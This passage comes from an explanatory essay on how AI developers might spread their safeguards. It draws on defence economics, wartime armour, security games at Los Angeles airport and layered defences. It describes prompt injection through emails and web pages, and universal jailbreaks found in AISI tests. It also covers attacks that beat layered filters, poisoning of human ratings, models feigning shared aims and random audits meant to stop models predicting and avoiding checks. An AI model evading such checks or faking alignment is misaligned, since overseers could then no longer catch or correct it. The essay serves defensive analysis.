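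Many systems face both kinds of threat. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) gives the example of public health, which faces both natural outbreaks and biological attacks. In the ten-unit example, the even split is better only if more than 37.5 per cent of attacks come from people who can pick the weaker side. Below that share, the defender should still put everything in front. So a developer needs to know what share of its attackers adapt, as well as what the cleverest ones can do.

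Powell also considers measures that protect every site at once, such as border controls. If each unit of general protection cut attackers' success rate by six percentage points on both sides, ten units would reduce it to 40 per cent, which is better than the even split. Limits on what an agent can do are general protection of this kind, because they apply whichever web page or email the malicious instruction came from.

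Protection is sometimes best spread unequally. Suppose a successful attack from the front does four times as much harm as one from the side, and the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. The best split is then eight units in front and two on the sides, so that an attack from either direction does the same expected harm. This somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to concentrate on weapons.

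Attackers target a weak defence only if getting past it serves their aims. Someone who wants to steal money will not try to build a biological weapon just because the weapons filter is weak. The assumption that an attacker picks the weakest side fits prompt injection better, since the thief can plant the same instruction in an email, a web page or a shared file, whichever is least protected.

### How far gunners adapted

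Gunners also adapted, within limits. The Finns tried heavier guns and several kinds of shell against the Il-2. *Archie, Flak, AAA, and SAM* (Werrell, 1988) includes photographs of German 20-millimetre guns aboard a train and of light anti-aircraft guns on motor vehicles, so the Germans could send guns along with the targets that fighter pilots liked to attack.

A gunner beside an airfield had a few seconds to fire at an aircraft whose pilot had chosen the path, and nothing above shows that gunners chose their angle of fire because they knew where a fighter lacked armour. The direction of ground fire was therefore much closer to the fixed threat in the example, and an air force could learn a good deal from past hits. For AI, a record of past attacks can go out of date as soon as attackers learn what the defence covers.

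### Security games

Researchers use Stackelberg security games to study defenders who must commit to a plan before an attacker moves. The defender has too few resources to protect everything, and the attacker studies the plan before picking a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the usual solution, in which the defender makes its choices partly at random. A guard who has two equally valuable buildings to protect and always watches the same one leaves the other open. If the guard instead picks a building at random each day, there is a 50% chance of guarding the one that is attacked, even if the attacker knows the method.

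The police at Los Angeles airport began using such a system in 2007 because they could not patrol every terminal. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), safety experts helped estimate how much harm an attack on each terminal would do, and the police used the system for ten years. Attacks were too rare to show whether the system prevented any. Fare dodging on the city's trains was common enough to give better evidence. In a 21-day trial in 2013, patrols planned with a security game caught significantly more people than the usual patrols. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers' schedules.

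Kim and colleagues want to use the same approach to decide where people should check AI systems. They argue that nobody can test every behaviour, so an organisation has to divide its reviewers among subjects such as coding, medicine and law. It should vary the checks at random, because anyone who can predict them can avoid them. The human ratings used in training should be checked in the same way, since corrupting only 1 to 5 per cent of them can noticeably change a model's answers. Unlike an aircraft designer, who can't move armour between flights, a developer can change which conversations it reviews every day.

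A security game can protect only the targets someone has listed, so it suits an airport, which knows all its terminals, better than an AI developer, which may not know all its targets. Kim and colleagues add that it is hard to estimate the harm from rare disasters, or to represent weaknesses that appear only when several tasks combine.

### Layers that fail separately or together

Developers can also use defence in depth, so that an attack by any route has to get past several layers. Engineers often picture these layers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up.

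*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from layered defences depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose there are ten layers, each fails one time in ten, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single layer.

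If one attack in a hundred exploits a flaw that all ten layers share, at least one in a hundred will succeed, which is 100 million times the rate for independent layers. The aircraft with two fuel lines had such a flaw, since an incendiary bullet through either line could destroy it.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into current training. They rely on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or supervision by someone less capable than the model. Dung and Mai judge that five of the conditions could defeat all three. One is that the model pretends to share its developers' aims. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and they ran no experiments.

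Experiments with ordinary questions also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter built on another company's model will have different blind spots, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave.

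The problem could be worse when one kind of model does several jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, protects and tests. If similar models do all three, the model that writes the software may introduce a flaw that the model protecting it overlooks and the model testing it never checks for.

These studies mostly concern wrong answers and flawed software, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real set of safeguards will fail together under attack. Estimating that requires testing the safeguards themselves.

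### What tests of layered defences show

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of leading AI companies by trying to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks.

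A fortyfold increase in effort is a real gain, especially against people less skilled than AISI's experts. But AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Layers can also look stronger than they are if nobody attacks them together. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that one layered defence stopped every standard attack on a collection of harmful requests, but failed on 71 per cent of those requests against an attack designed for layered defences.

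Layers are more likely to fail separately when they work in different ways. Text that fools both a model and a filter should have less effect on fixed rules in ordinary software, such as CaMeL's.

Extra layers also help only on the routes where developers put them. AISI often found a model much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse, and some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. The same thing happens in the ten-unit example when the defender keeps adding protection to the front.
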